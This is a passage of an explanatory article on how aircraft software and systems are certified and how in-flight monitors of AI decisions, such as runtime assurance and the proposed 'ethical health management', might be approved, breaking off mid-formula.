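# Certifying monitors of AI decisions in aircraft under DO-178C and ARP4761

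## How aircraft software and systems are certified

In aircraft certification, a public authority establishes that an aircraft design is safe enough to enter service, using evidence the manufacturer produces. According to the Aerospace Industries Association's *Considering Security of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Essential in Aviation* (2024), authorities such as the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) grant a type certificate, which approves the design, only after reviewing and accepting that evidence.

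Aircraft manufacturers rely largely on two documents to show that an airliner's software and the systems around it are safe. DO-178C (ED-12C in Europe) is guidance for developing and checking airborne software. ARP4761, revised in 2023 as ARP4761A, sets out methods for finding an aircraft system's hazards and showing that the risk is acceptable. A companion, ARP4754B, covers the development of the aircraft and its systems, from which the software requirements are derived. Engineers wrote all three for functions whose behaviour people specify in advance. Some now propose to let artificial intelligence (AI) make decisions in flight, with a decision monitor that checks what the AI proposes to do and can accept, flag, block or replace it. In 2025 Samir Khan and Takehisa Yairi proposed a monitor that would also enforce ethical rules, under the name "ethical health management".

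Suppose a manufacturer wants to certify a large aeroplane that can choose an emergency landing site and fly there by itself if the engines stop or both pilots collapse. Assume for now that it chooses the site with ordinary software that ranks the runways in a database.

### Law, guidance and the people who write them

The manufacturer's obligation comes from section 25.1309 of the US federal aviation regulations, which applies to nearly all systems on large aeroplanes. The current text comes from the FAA's final rule *System Safety Assessments* (2024), which took effect on 26 September 2024. It covers failure conditions, which are the effects of failures or errors on the aircraft and the people in or near it. A catastrophic failure condition must be "extremely improbable" and must not result from any single failure. A hazardous one must be "extremely remote" and a major one "remote". EASA's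 counterpart, CS-25, differs slightly from the American text, so a manufacturer that wants approval from both authorities must satisfy both.

Section 25.1309 specifies the required result but not the method. The methods come from consensus standards, which engineers from across the industry write in committees. According to the aviation news outlet The Air Current, a joint committee of SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE maintains ARP4754B and ARP4761A, while the standards organisation RTCA publishes DO-178C. These bodies cannot make law, but their documents gain official standing when an authority recognises them as an acceptable means of compliance, a route to approval that it has agreed in advance to accept.

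The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) recognizes DO-178C as an acceptable way to comply with the regulations. The circular is not mandatory, but an applicant who chooses DO-178C must follow it in all applicable respects. The FAA's *Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2011) likewise recognizes ARP4754A, which has since been replaced by a newer edition. Under the 2011 circular, the FAA may ask for more evidence or for design changes if it comes to believe that following the guidance would not meet the regulation, a reservation that matters for anything new.

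That reservation could well apply to the landing-site function. The FAA's *Q1 2026 Transport Airplane Issues List* (2026) warns that an autopilot flying an emergency descent may need an issue paper, a document in which the FAA and one applicant settle how to show compliance on a point the general guidance leaves open. An autopilot that also picks the destination would be a larger step. The same list states that the 2011 circular addresses the required aspects of ARP4754B, so applicants have a basis for using the new edition even though the FAA has not updated the circular for it.

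SAE International's *Guidelines for Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2023), known as ARP4754B, covers the development cycle from aircraft functions down to systems. It refers readers to DO-178C for software and to ARP4761A for safety assessment. ARP4761A, SAE International's *Guidelines for Conducting the Safety Assessment Process on Civil Aircraft* (2023), gives the procedures for that assessment. It does not cover security threats or the assessment of aircraft already in service, and it states that other processes may work equally well. DO-178C applies once a requirement has been assigned to software. It sets objectives for each stage of the work and describes activities that can meet them and the evidence that the developer should have at the end.

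### From hazard to probability target

Work on the landing-site function starts with a functional hazard assessment, in which engineers consider what would happen if each function of the aeroplane stopped working or worked wrongly. They do this before deciding how to build the system. An example in the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a guide to complying with section 25.1309, shows why this is possible even for complicated software. A system that predicts windshear, a sudden change of wind, may be complex, but its potential failures are false alerts, misleading information and the loss of the ability to predict. The landing-site function also has a short list of potential failures. It may offer no site, offer a bad one, offer a good one too late, or take over when there is no emergency.

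The engineers then grade each item by its effects, taking into account the phase of flight, the weather and what the crew can do. If the function fails and the pilots know it, they choose a site themselves, as they do today, but with a heavier workload, which might make this a major failure condition. If the pilots are unconscious, losing the function may kill everyone on board. If the aeroplane flies to a bad site and nobody intervenes, the failure is catastrophic. The engineers have to use judgement and trials to decide how much credit to give an alert crew, since the FAA does not consider it feasible to quantify crew errors.

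The table lists the five grades with the FAA targets for large aeroplanes. The last column shows each grade's usual assurance level, which is the rigour that developers must apply.

| Failure condition | Typical effect | Allowed probability | Average per flight hour | Assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No requirement | No requirement | E |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew | Probable | About 1 in 1,000 or less | D |
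| Major | Significantly smaller margins, possible injuries | Remote | About 1 in 100,000 or less | C |
| Hazardous | Crew too burdened to rely on, or a few serious or fatal injuries | Extremely remote | About 1 in 10 million or less | B |
| Catastrophic | Multiple fatalities, usually with loss of the aeroplane | Extremely improbable | About 1 in a billion or less | A |

Applicants do not have to calculate anything for minor conditions. "Multiple" fatalities means two or more, so a landing that kills two people gets the same grade on the scale as one that kills two hundred. People outside the aeroplane also count, although the FAA's examples are ground crew and mechanics rather than members of the public on the ground.

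The figure of one in a billion has a less exact origin than its appearance suggests. In the 1960s the British authority, which was then certifying Concorde, took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and guessed that a tenth of them came from the design of aircraft systems. All the systems together should therefore cause fewer than one in ten million. It later assumed that an aeroplane has at most a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

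10⁻⁶ × 0.1 = 10⁻⁷ for all systems, and 10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ for each condition.

The FAA adopted the approach in 1982 and has kept the values because it judges that the safety aeroplanes have achieved with them in service remains acceptable. It does not treat the values as accident-rate goals, and it will not accept a calculated probability alone if experience shows that the event can happen. A fleet of 1,000 aeroplanes that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years accumulates 90 million hours. If a given catastrophic condition has a probability of exactly 10⁻⁹ per hour, the chance that it ever occurs in that fleet is about 9 per cent.

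Engineers normally calculate the hourly probability of a failure condition by dividing its probability on a typical flight by the length of that flight. If the danger is confined to one phase, such as the approach, the FAA does not let them average it over a long flight, and they divide by one hour instead. Engineers may also account for how rarely a protective function is needed. For example, if emergencies that require the landing-site function occur once in 100,000 flight hours, and a hardware fault corrupts the choice of site one time in 10,000, the probability of both is one in a billion per flight hour, provided the two are independent. This reduction does not apply to an unwanted takeover on a healthy flight, which can happen without an emergency.

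The designer must assume that any single element can fail on any flight, whatever its calculated probability of failure, and must show that the result would not be catastrophic. The landing-site function would therefore need a second channel or some other independent protection. The FAA treats multiple failures as one unless the applicant can show that they are independent, so two computers that depend on a single position sensor would not meet this requirement.

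### Failures, errors and assurance levels

Two computers that run the same program also share every mistake in it. Certification treats such mistakes, called development errors, differently from failures. The FAA defines a failure as an occurrence after which a component no longer functions as intended. A development error is a mistake in requirements, design or implementation that may cause a failure but is not itself one.

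Engineers can estimate how often a position sensor will wear out from records of thousands like it. Software errors do not come from wear. If a programmer compares a runway length in feet with a landing distance in metres, the program will accept runways that are far too short, on every aeroplane in the fleet, whenever the same circumstances recur. *Aviation Software*, from Australia's military regulator, the Defence Aviation Safety Authority (DASA), explains that because software fails consistently under the same inputs or conditions, engineers can identify the consequences of a software failure but cannot assign it a likelihood. They therefore set the assurance level according to the worst credible failure condition.

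In principle, a software error causes failures at some rate, because the circumstances that trigger it occur with some frequency. But developers cannot calculate that frequency for an error they have not found, and they remove the errors they find. Testing is also little help in measuring rates this low. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that errors cause a catastrophe less than once in a billion hours, a developer would need about three billion hours of realistic operation without a catastrophe, or some 340,000 years on a single test rig.

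Exhaustive tests and direct inspection have traditionally caught the mistakes in simple systems, according to the FAA. When systems perform complex functions or depend on one another, engineers may be unable to determine all the possible states, or the number of tests may be impractical. Developers of these systems therefore use development assurance, which the FAA defines as the planned and systematic actions that give adequate confidence that errors "have been identified and corrected". Developers must show more rigour when the possible effects are more severe.

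According to the FAA, the system safety process assigns a minimum assurance level based on the severity of the failure conditions, and the developer must then satisfy every DO-178C objective for that level. A function that could fly an aeroplane full of people to an unsuitable site would start at level A. Engineers assign a level to the function and to each item, meaning the hardware or software that carries it out, and the FAA has to agree to both. The FAA also asks to be told about any project that would use level C flight-management software for operations in the hazardous class, because this departs from the usual match between severity and level.

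The same severity grade determines both the probability target and the assurance level, but they address different causes of failure. The FAA uses probability targets only for hazards that are "statistically controllable", such as parts that break. For development errors, an applicant has only the record of how carefully people worked and what they checked, so Level A does not mean that the software goes wrong less than once in a billion hours. Whether that record justifies as much confidence as a probability target does is a matter of engineering judgement and service history, not calculation.

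### From requirement to tested code

Once the level is fixed, engineers write requirements for the function in increasing detail. A requirement for the aeroplane might be that, after a loss of all thrust, it shall choose a site that it can reach and stop on. The matching requirement for the system might be that the function shall reject any runway shorter than the calculated landing distance plus a margin. Design choices add further requirements, called derived requirements, such as that the answer must arrive within two seconds. Engineers send these back to the people doing the safety assessment, because a design choice can create a hazard that nobody had considered.

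Software developers refine the rule until it is detailed enough to code, and testers then run the code to check that it follows the rule. They might test it with a runway one metre too short, one of exactly the required length and one with no length in the database. At the higher assurance levels, the developer documents which code implements each requirement and which test checks it. An inspector can trace these links in either direction, including from any piece of code back to the requirement it implements.

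This checking is verification, which determines whether the product meets its requirements. Validation determines whether the requirements themselves are right, and the FAA expects development assurance to include both. Suppose that the longest runway within reach is closed and covered with parked aircraft, but the database still lists it and no requirement mentions closures. If the function selects that runway, the code meets its requirements and would pass every test derived from them, even though the aeroplane cannot use the runway.

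Validation at this level belongs mainly to ARP4754B. Software developers working under DO-178C build to system requirements that other people have already judged complete and correct. They may notice a gap and report it, but they can also do excellent work and still implement a wrong requirement exactly as written.

### Components that learn

Now suppose that the manufacturer wants the function to consider open fields as well as runways. Nobody can write a usable rule for what a flat, empty field looks like from a camera at 3,000 feet. A developer would instead train a neural network, a program with many adjustable numerical weights, on images that people have labelled. *Towards certifiable AI in aviation* (Bello, Geißler et al., 2024) describes the usual procedure. The developer divides the data into three parts. A training program repeatedly runs the first part through the network, each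 time adjusting the weights to reduce the error. Developers use the second part during training to check whether the network is merely memorising its examples. They use the third part, which the network has not yet seen, for the final test. They may then remove connections or store the weights less precisely so that the network fits the aircraft's computer. Finally, they freeze the network.

A learned component is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data and is fixed before flight. The Air Current points out that a frozen model on suitable hardware may be deterministic, giving the same output every time for the same input. If such a model mistakes a flooded field for a meadow, it will do so whenever it receives that image. This is more like a development error in a program than a fault in a worn sensor, and a second copy of the network offers no protection against it.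 Unlike conventional code, however, a particular weight cannot be traced to a requirement. An inspector who asks why it has its value will find only the training data and the training procedure.

If a component keeps learning in service, its weights change after approval. Two initially identical aeroplanes could then choose different fields, and test results from before delivery would apply to a version that no longer flies. Bello and colleagues note that any change to a network after freezing reopens the entire qualification process. A developer can still collect images from the fleet, retrain the network on the ground and submit the new version for approval, because the network in flight stays fixed between approvals. Aviation's first certification efforts for machine learning concentrate on frozen models.

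## Kinds of monitor and how each is approved today

A frozen neural network repeats its mistakes, and developers cannot count on finding them all before delivery. Engineers therefore propose monitoring these networks in flight. Aircraft already carry many monitors, but they differ in what they observe and what they are allowed to do, and a route to approval for one kind may not suit another.

On the aeroplane with the landing-site function, an equipment-health monitor might have reported for weeks that an engine was shedding metal into its oil. An input monitor would compare the camera's pictures with the conditions the network was trained for, and might warn of snow on the ground if no training image showed it. A runtime-assurance monitor would check that the aeroplane stayed within its flight envelope (the range of speeds, heights and manoeuvres in which it can fly safely) and trigger a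 backup if it were about to hit a ridge. A decision monitor would check the chosen field before the aeroplane turned towards it, and might reject it as too short or too close to a school.

| Kind | What it observes | What it may do | When it acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment-health monitor | Wear and faults in physical parts | Alert mechanics or crew, or take the place of an inspection | Often hours or weeks before a failure |
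| Input monitor | Data entering a learned component, and the conditions around the aircraft | Mark the component's output as invalid, or trigger a backup | Before other systems use the output |
| Runtime-assurance monitor of the flight envelope | The aircraft's state and path | Switch control to a backup | Often seconds before the aircraft would cross a limit |
| Decision monitor | A proposed action | Accept, flag, block or replace it | Before the aircraft carries out the action |
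| Audit after the flight (not a monitor) | Recordings | Lead to changes for later flights | After landing |

An audit can establish that the network's decision was bad and lead the manufacturer to retrain it, but it cannot help the people on that flight. The same equipment may both protect a flight and supply data for a later audit. In *Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products*, a set of preliminary recommendations from NASA, Brat and Pai (2023) recommend that monitors record their data so that investigators can reconstruct incidents and look for early signs of trouble.

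The difference between guarding an envelope and checking a decision also applies to road vehicles. According to *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026), earlier vehicle safety filters deal mainly with immediate dangers, such as a collision or an impossible manoeuvre. The framework checks whether, after a high-level command, the vehicle could still reach its checkpoints, stay out of restricted regions and finish within its remaining budget. An aeroplane gliding steadily towards a flooded field presents the same problem, because its speed, attitude and height may all be normal until it touches down.

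### Runtime assurance step by step

Runtime assurance lets an untrusted function control an aircraft while trusted functions are available to replace it. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21, 2021) describes the architecture. It combines an untrusted "complex function" with four trusted parts: an input manager, a safety monitor, a switch and at least one backup, called a recovery function.

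The complex function produces a command, such as a turn towards a field. Meanwhile, the input manager checks the data that the trusted parts will use. It rejects impossible values, such as a compass heading of 400 degrees, and compares independent measurements. The safety monitor then compares the command, the aircraft's behaviour or both with a threshold. The switch passes the command through unless the threshold is crossed, in which case the monitor selects a recovery function and the switch connects it to the controls. ASTM requires exactly one source of output at any time, so that two functions never steer at once. The monitor may later return control to the complex function, but designers should prevent frequent switching back and forth, known as "chattering".

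The threshold lies inside a wider set of limits, the predefined bounds, so the backup has room to work before those bounds are crossed. The designer has planned for the threshold to be crossed, but if the bounds are crossed, the runtime-assurance system has failed.

How much room it needs depends on how the aircraft can move. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe the aircraft's position, speed and so on by a state x, and write each safety constraint as a function φ(x) that must never fall below zero. For two aircraft that must stay at least 30 metres apart, the function is

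φ(x) = distance between the aircraft in metres − 30.

Two aircraft 31 metres apart satisfy this constraint, but if they are closing fast, no control input can keep them from violating it. Hobbs and colleagues therefore distinguish the constraint set C_A, which contains every state that satisfies the constraints now, from a safe set C_S inside it. An aircraft that starts in the safe set stays there under a given controller:

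if x(t₀) is in C_S, then x(t) is in C_S for all t ≥ t₀.

The safe set depends on the backup controller. For example, if an airliner has no thrust at 5,000 feet and no runway within gliding distance, it is already outside the safe set of any backup that can land only on runways, even though it has not hit anything.

Delay uses up part of the available room. ASTM requires designers to account for the whole sequence from sensor input to the end of the recovery, including the time to detect the problem, select and start a recovery function, switch to it and complete the manoeuvre. For a descending aircraft, a simplified version of the calculation is:

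height needed = descent rate × (detection time + switching time) + height lost in the recovery manoeuvre.

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) has performed this sequence in service. Hobbs and colleagues describe a May 2016 incident in which an F-16 student pilot lost consciousness over Arizona during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An instructor in another aircraft ordered the student to recover three times, as the F-16 passed 12,500, 11,000 and 9,000 feet. At about the time of the third call, Auto GCAS took control, rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. At the average rate of descent, more than 900 feet per second, another half-second of delay would have used up more than 450 feet.

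ASTM uses ground-collision avoidance as a worked example, with the pilot as the "unassured function". Pilots are licensed, but in rare cases they are disoriented or unconscious. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports that the system has saved 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. The manufacturer Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* page lists 13 pilots and 12 saves.

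This record is good evidence that the architecture works against one hazard, although a military system's record does not show what a civil authority would approve. The hazard also suits the method, because computers can compare the aircraft's path with the terrain and a single type of manoeuvre usually removes the danger. A decision monitor that rejects a landing site has no equivalent manoeuvre. An aeroplane without thrust cannot hold its height while a computer searches for an alternative, so the backup has to supply another site. Some of the filters that Hobbs and colleagues describe change a command only as much as safety requires. That suits a steering angle but not a choice of landing site, because the midpoint between two good fields may be a wood.

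### What ASTM and NASA require

ASTM lists F3269-21 as active and includes it in the contents of its 2026 volume. The committee wrote the standard with unmanned aircraft in mind but notes that parts may apply to crewed ones. An FAA engineer co-wrote Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues' explanation of the reasoning behind the revision, but that alone does not make the standard an accepted means of compliance for an airliner.

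ASTM presents runtime assurance as an alternative to assuring the complex function during design. A manufacturer could use a neural network, or automotive software whose source code it cannot obtain, and upgrade it later with few changes to the approval. The trusted parts, which are the monitor, switch and backup, must still reach the assurance level required by the safety assessment. ASTM refers designers to documents that include ARP4761 for that assessment. Much of the certification work therefore moves from the complex function to the trusted parts.

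Designers must also calculate where the arrangement works. ASTM defines its coverage as

D_RTA = (D_RF1 ∪ D_RF2 ∪ …) ∩ (D_M1 ∪ D_M2 ∪ …).

The designer must show that each recovery function keeps the aircraft safe in a set of conditions, D_RF, and that each monitor detects misbehaviour in a set of conditions, D_M. A condition is covered only if at least one monitor and at least one recovery function work there, and the designer must ensure that the system operates only under covered conditions.

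This severely restricts the landing-site function. If the backup is the ordinary program that ranks runways in a database, it can cover only emergencies in which a suitable runway is within reach. The manufacturer wanted the network mainly for emergencies in which none is, and runtime assurance cannot cover those because the backup has no site to offer.

Brat and Pai agree with ASTM on most points but differ over the monitored function. They think a developer who adds a monitor must still assure that function. The applicant must show that the whole integrated system is safe, and assuring the function gives further protection against unforeseen interactions. They note that ASTM tells designers not to use runtime assurance to make up for poor design of the complex function, and they argue that assurance objectives are the basis for judging whether a design is poor. Hobbs and colleagues value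 being able to change the untrusted controller without verifying the monitor again, but they also want some confidence in the controller.

NASA's position is the safer one for emergency landings, because the aeroplane loses height even when the monitor is right to reject a site. If it sinks at 1,500 feet per minute, and each new proposal and check takes 20 seconds, it loses 500 feet for every rejected site. A network that often proposes bad sites could use up all the available height even if the monitor rejects every one.

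Brat and Pai's other recommendations resemble ordinary development assurance. Developers should derive the monitor's specification from validated system requirements and trace it to the code and back. They should identify hazards the monitor introduces, keep it as independent as possible from the function it observes, and verify that the backup works from any state in which the monitor might switch to it. Brat and Pai accept that a more safety-critical monitor may justify more false warnings. This tradeoff is reasonable when a pilot can ignore the warning, but a false override during an emergency landing could make the aircraft abandon the only landing site within reach.

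In *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems*, Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023) consider a design in which the monitor, switch and backup must all meet assurance level A. They conclude that the AI function would need at least level C under current processes. The monitor would have to detect all of the function's failure conditions under all operating conditions, and none of those failure conditions could be allowed to disable it. Physical or software separation might protect the monitor, but Fenn and colleagues consider it unclear whether anyone can meet the detection requirements for an AI function.

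### Checking inputs and decisions

Civil aviation already uses conventional input monitors. Brat and Pai give the example of receiver autonomous integrity monitoring. A satellite-navigation receiver uses redundant distance measurements to test whether its signals are geometrically consistent. If one satellite's signal is faulty, its measurement disagrees with the rest, and the receiver can warn the crew. A single photograph of a field has no comparable redundant measurements.

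Monitors for learned components often look instead for inputs unlike the training data. Fenn and colleagues point out that many such detectors are themselves products of machine learning, so the developer faces the original certification problem again with the monitor. The developer can also define the conditions in which the network works and measure them with a separate sensor. For example, the monitor could disconnect a network trained on clear daylight images when visibility falls below a limit. This protects only against conditions the designer already knows are harmful. An input can also resemble the training data and still produce a wrong answer, as when a thin sheet of floodwater looks like wet grass.

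Separate sensors also have a drawback. Fenn and colleagues cite researchers who argue that the main system will surely have better perception than its monitor. In that case, the monitor could reject a good picture of the ground because its own is worse.

If a monitor checks the network's output, its designer doesn't need to understand how the network turned a picture into a choice, but must define which outputs are safe. Fenn and colleagues consider this difficult, especially if the monitor does not receive the network's inputs. A simple program can check whether a proposed landing field is within gliding distance, but to check whether the field is dry, the monitor needs perception too.

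Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) raises the same doubt about whether designers can make monitors and backups that are easier to verify than the learned component. The company's demonstration used a more manageable task, taxiing, in which the aircraft can stop when its monitors find a problem. A learned component estimated the position of the taxiway's centreline from camera images, and several conventional monitors were designed to keep the aircraft on the pavement without stopping it unnecessarily.

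An applicant could build part of the certification case for a decision monitor from existing documents. F3269-21 can supply the architecture, because it allows a monitor to check the complex function's output directly. DO-178C would apply to conventional monitor software, and ARP4761A to the effects of its failures. The applicant and the authority would still have to agree on what makes a decision bad. Khan and Yairi's proposal approaches this problem through health management, where operators can already obtain official permission to rely on a monitor.

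### Airworthiness credit for health monitoring

Bearings shed metal into an engine's oil as they wear, and mechanics can look for the debris on magnetic plugs called chip detectors. *Guidance for the Certification and Continued Airworthiness of IVHM Functions for Aviation*, a 2025 review by Rajamani, gives an example in which mechanics inspect the plugs every 100 flight hours. The manufacturer then installs a sensor that measures debris continuously and raises an alert above a set level. While the sensor is working, mechanics need to inspect the plugs only every 500 hours.

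Rajamani calls this saving a "maintenance credit". If engineers design the sensor into a new engine, there is no older schedule to measure a saving against. Rajamani and the recent SAE documents therefore use the broader term "airworthiness credit", which means permission to rely on a monitor's output in place of an inspection or another action needed to keep the aircraft fit to fly.

In the United States, such credit requires approval of both the equipment and its use. The FAA's *Operational Authorization of Integrated Aircraft Health Management Systems* (2022, editorially updated December 2025) describes a system as "certified for credit" if its design approval allows it to add to, replace or intervene in accepted maintenance practices. The airline also needs an authorisation, operations specification D302, and must notify its FAA office at least 90 days before it starts using the system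 for credit. The airline's staff may then make an "airworthiness determination", which means using the system's data alone to judge whether the monitored equipment is in a condition for safe operation.

A suitably certificated person remains responsible for that determination. The airline also needs a plan for missing data, which may mean mechanics go back to the older manual task. The FAA does not let health monitoring replace its "required inspection items", a category of mandatory inspection.

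MSG-3, the method for planning airliner maintenance, also allows for health monitoring. Planners grade the consequences of each functional failure, then assign scheduled tasks to address its causes. Rajamani reports that a third level of analysis now lets them consider whether a health monitor can replace a task completely or, as with the oil sensor, in part.

SAE International has published two guides for applicants. *A Process for Utilizing Aerospace Propulsion Health Management Systems for Airworthiness Credit* (ARP5987A, 2024) covers engines and addresses a gap in the guidance for ground computers that analyse engine data. *Utilizing Integrated Vehicle Health Management Systems for Airworthiness Credit* (ARP7122, 2025) extends the process to the whole aircraft and includes a checklist of nine questions. According to Rajamani, one question concerns the justification for the monitor, six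 concern its design and the protection against its failures, and two concern its documentation and continued validation.

Neither guide sets assurance levels or specifies how much mitigation and evidence are enough. The applicant and the regulator have to settle that case by case. ARP7122 does not replace DO-178C, and software aboard the aircraft still has to satisfy the usual guidance.

Health monitors so far have only limited responsibility in commercial aviation. Meissner, Pohya and colleagues (2025), in *Regulatory pathways to certifiable condition based maintenance solutions in aviation*, find that guidance is sparser for large aeroplanes than for helicopters, and that current uses are confined to non-critical maintenance tasks or to avoiding unexpected breakdowns. Henry, Dogga and colleagues (2026), in *An Interpretable Fuzzy Tree for Turbofan Remaining Useful Life*, likewise describe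 credit under MSG-3 as limited to non-safety tasks. Rajamani, however, thinks the new documents make wider use easier, including in safety-critical systems. Even so, approval to skip a routine inspection is a weak precedent for approving a monitor that chooses where an airliner lands.

### Where the health analogy fails

Brat and Pai describe the detection, isolation and repair of equipment faults as a hardware-centred variant of runtime assurance. In both fields, a monitor compares observed behaviour with expected behaviour and triggers a response. They differ more in how people find out whether the monitor was right.

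When a monitor predicts that a hydraulic pump will fail, mechanics can remove the pump and a workshop can take it apart to measure the wear. Rajamani calls such teardown data the most direct way to validate a health monitor's analysis. The FAA also asks operators that lack a formal surveillance system for their maintenance programme to report faults that a certified monitor missed and faults that it signalled but a shop test did not confirm. Across a fleet, records like these let engineers estimate how often the monitor misses faults and how often it raises false alarms.

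Physical checks do not always settle whether a signalled fault was real. Henry and colleagues cite a figure of roughly one signalled fault in six that ends with "no fault found". Some of these may be false alarms and others intermittent faults that did not recur in the workshop, but the part can still be tested again.

Suppose a decision monitor rejects a field and sends the aeroplane to a runway, where several passengers are hurt in the landing. Investigators can check some of the facts behind the decision by visiting the field, measuring its length and testing the soil. But they cannot observe how a landing there would have gone, or measure how much extra danger to people near the field would have been acceptable for the sake of the passengers. Even a safe landing would not show that the decision was right, since a reckless choice can end safely by luck.

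Simulation can help, but it also works better for equipment. Henry and colleagues used data from 99 simulated engines. For each measure of component health, they tried all 286 combinations of three sensors. No combination met their standard for diagnosing the fan or the low-pressure compressor from average readings in cruise. The simulator provided each engine's true internal condition, so they could identify components that the monitor could not diagnose.

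Testers of a decision monitor can use simulation to estimate whether an aeroplane would stop before the end of a field. They would also need examples of decisions that people have labelled acceptable or unacceptable, using a rule or their own judgement. A successful test would show that the monitor agrees with those labels, but not that the labels are right.

The analogy is also weak on prediction. A pump wears gradually, so engineers can estimate its remaining life and replace it before it fails. A frozen network does not wear, so it has no remaining life to estimate. A monitor could still track changes around the network, such as a deteriorating camera or new houses on fields that used to be empty.

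The responses to doubtful or missing data also differ. A mechanic can inspect the engine after landing if an oil sensor gives a doubtful reading, but no manual inspection is possible when a decision monitor loses its data during a glide with both pilots unconscious.

### Is a no-fly zone a matter of safety, law or ethics?

Compliance with a no-fly zone seems easier to check because the zone's boundary is a line on a map. A conventional program can predict whether a proposed route crosses that line, and testers can check the answer. Engineers classify this check in different ways. Collins Aerospace lists a geofence, a virtual boundary for an aircraft, as a safety property alongside the flight envelope, while *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* treats restricted regions as part of whether a mission is feasible.

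NASA included a similar check in its Expandable Variable Autonomy Architecture, a joint project with the FAA and the US Defense Department that NASA intended partly to inform FAA certification guidelines. NASA flight-tested how the system resolved conflicts between monitors in a setting with a geofence, a no-fly zone and a 600-foot obstacle. The system also had a monitor for privacy and personal space, and a component called the "Moral Compass". According to Mobility Engineering's *Autonomy Architecture Prevents Aviation Accidents*, the Moral Compass gives control to the highest-priority task after weighing the odds of safety. As described, this is closer to ranking risks than to applying a general theory of ethics.

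The code for a no-fly zone may be the same whatever the zone protects. If the zone surrounds a firing range, entering it endangers the aircraft, and the safety assessment can grade the severity. If the zone protects residents from noise or cameras, an aircraft may cross it without any effect on safety, although the operator may have broken the law. The reason for the zone is purely ethical only when neither safety nor the law requires it, for example if a manufacturer keeps its aircraft away from a funeral out of respect for the people there.

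An emergency complicates all three. Suppose the only runway within gliding distance lies beyond a privacy zone. Section 91.3 of the US federal aviation regulations lets the pilot in command deviate from the flight rules as far as an in-flight emergency requires. A monitor that always blocked the route would therefore be stricter than the law, and could kill everyone on board even while working correctly. If the designer adds an emergency exception, someone has to specify when it applies and which dangers justify it.

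F3269-21 requires an arbitrator when several monitors might make conflicting recommendations. ASTM suggests that designers could give priority to the recovery function with the lowest-risk outcome. If avoiding a privacy zone would endanger the passengers, this rule would send the aeroplane across the zone. If the zone covers a full stadium, the lowest-risk choice depends on how the designer weighs the passengers' chances of survival against the danger to the crowd, and the standard does not specify how to weigh them.

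## The proposal for ethical health management

Khan and Yairi (2025), in *Trustworthy Autonomy through Ethics-Aware Integrity Monitoring*, propose a formula for choices such as whether an aeroplane should glide over a full stadium when that is the only way to reach safety. The formula would weigh the passengers against the crowd, and a monitoring system would apply it in flight. The article appeared in October 2025 in a journal of prognostics and health management (PHM), the engineering field that detects faults in equipment and predicts its remaining life. Khan and Yairi would run an ethics monitor beside the health monitor, resolve conflicts between the two in a single program, and log the results on a blockchain.

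### Unethical decisions as faults

Khan and Yairi argue that designers should treat ethical violations as "a form of system health degradation", which a monitor can detect and correct as it would a physical fault. As software takes over high-level decisions from people, those decisions can also deteriorate or break rules, and a monitor that checks only the hardware will miss these failures. "Ethical health management" is a possible new discipline in which health-monitoring engineers and AI ethicists would jointly define a "decision fault".

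The proposal's best argument for combining the two monitors is that physical faults often cause the ethical problems. An aircraft with healthy motors seldom has to choose between endangering its passengers and people on the ground. A drone with a drifting position sensor may enter a no-fly zone even though its planner is sound. If the monitors were separate, the ethics monitor might flag the route without finding the sensor fault, and the health monitor might report the fault without checking where the drone was heading.

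In an earlier paper in the same journal, *Ethics in Prognostics and Health Management*, Goebel, Smith and Bajwa (2019) suggested making ethics a top-level design requirement and deriving measurable requirements from it. For safety, these might include a temperature limit and an acceptable rate of false alarms, and for privacy, a limit on how long a company keeps data. They pointed out that engineers already make ethical choices when they set alarms. For example, engineers weigh lives against money when they choose how often a rocket's abort system may raise a false alarm or miss a real emergency. Goebel and colleagues were sceptical that anyone would soon build satisfactory ethical behaviour into an AI system, so they concentrated on what engineers can specify and measure. Khan and Yairi's proposal moves part of the ethical judgement from the design stage to the flight.

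However, "degradation" poorly describes the proposal's main example, in which an AI chooses a landing site that endangers bystanders because it considers only the passengers' survival. The AI does exactly what its designers specified, so it has not deteriorated. In certification terms, the missing requirement is a development error that validation should catch. A monitor could still be useful as a second line of defence, in case a planner with the right requirements fails to meet them.

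### From sensor readings to a decision

The framework starts with measurements that include altitude, vibration, fuel and temperature, along with the AI's confidence in its decision and the cost its planner assigns to the route. Physical measurements go to the health module, and data about the AI's decisions go to the ethics module. The listed inputs do not include a count of people on the ground, although the ethics module needs information about the danger to them.

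The health module combines three established techniques. The simplest subtracts the value a model predicts from the value a sensor measures:

r = y_measured − y_model.

The module compares sensor readings with the model's predictions and reports a fault if the difference exceeds a threshold. For example, if the model predicts a motor temperature of 80 degrees and the sensor reads 110, the difference is 30 degrees. A Kalman filter estimates a hidden condition, such as wear, from noisy measurements and projects when that condition will reach a limit. An autoencoder, a neural network trained to reproduce normal data, reveals unfamiliar conditions because it reproduces their data poorly. The module then reports the equipment as OK, degraded or critical and estimates its remaining life.

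The ethics module first applies hard constraints, of which the article gives three:

- C₁: the aircraft is never inside a no-fly zone.
- C₂: R_public ≤ R_max, so the risk to bystanders stays below a limit.
- C₃: P(failure) ≤ θ, so the predicted probability of equipment failure stays below a limit.

A filter called a shield blocks any action that violates a constraint. The module also calculates how far an action departs from expected behaviour:

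D(a) = ‖f(a) − f_norm‖².

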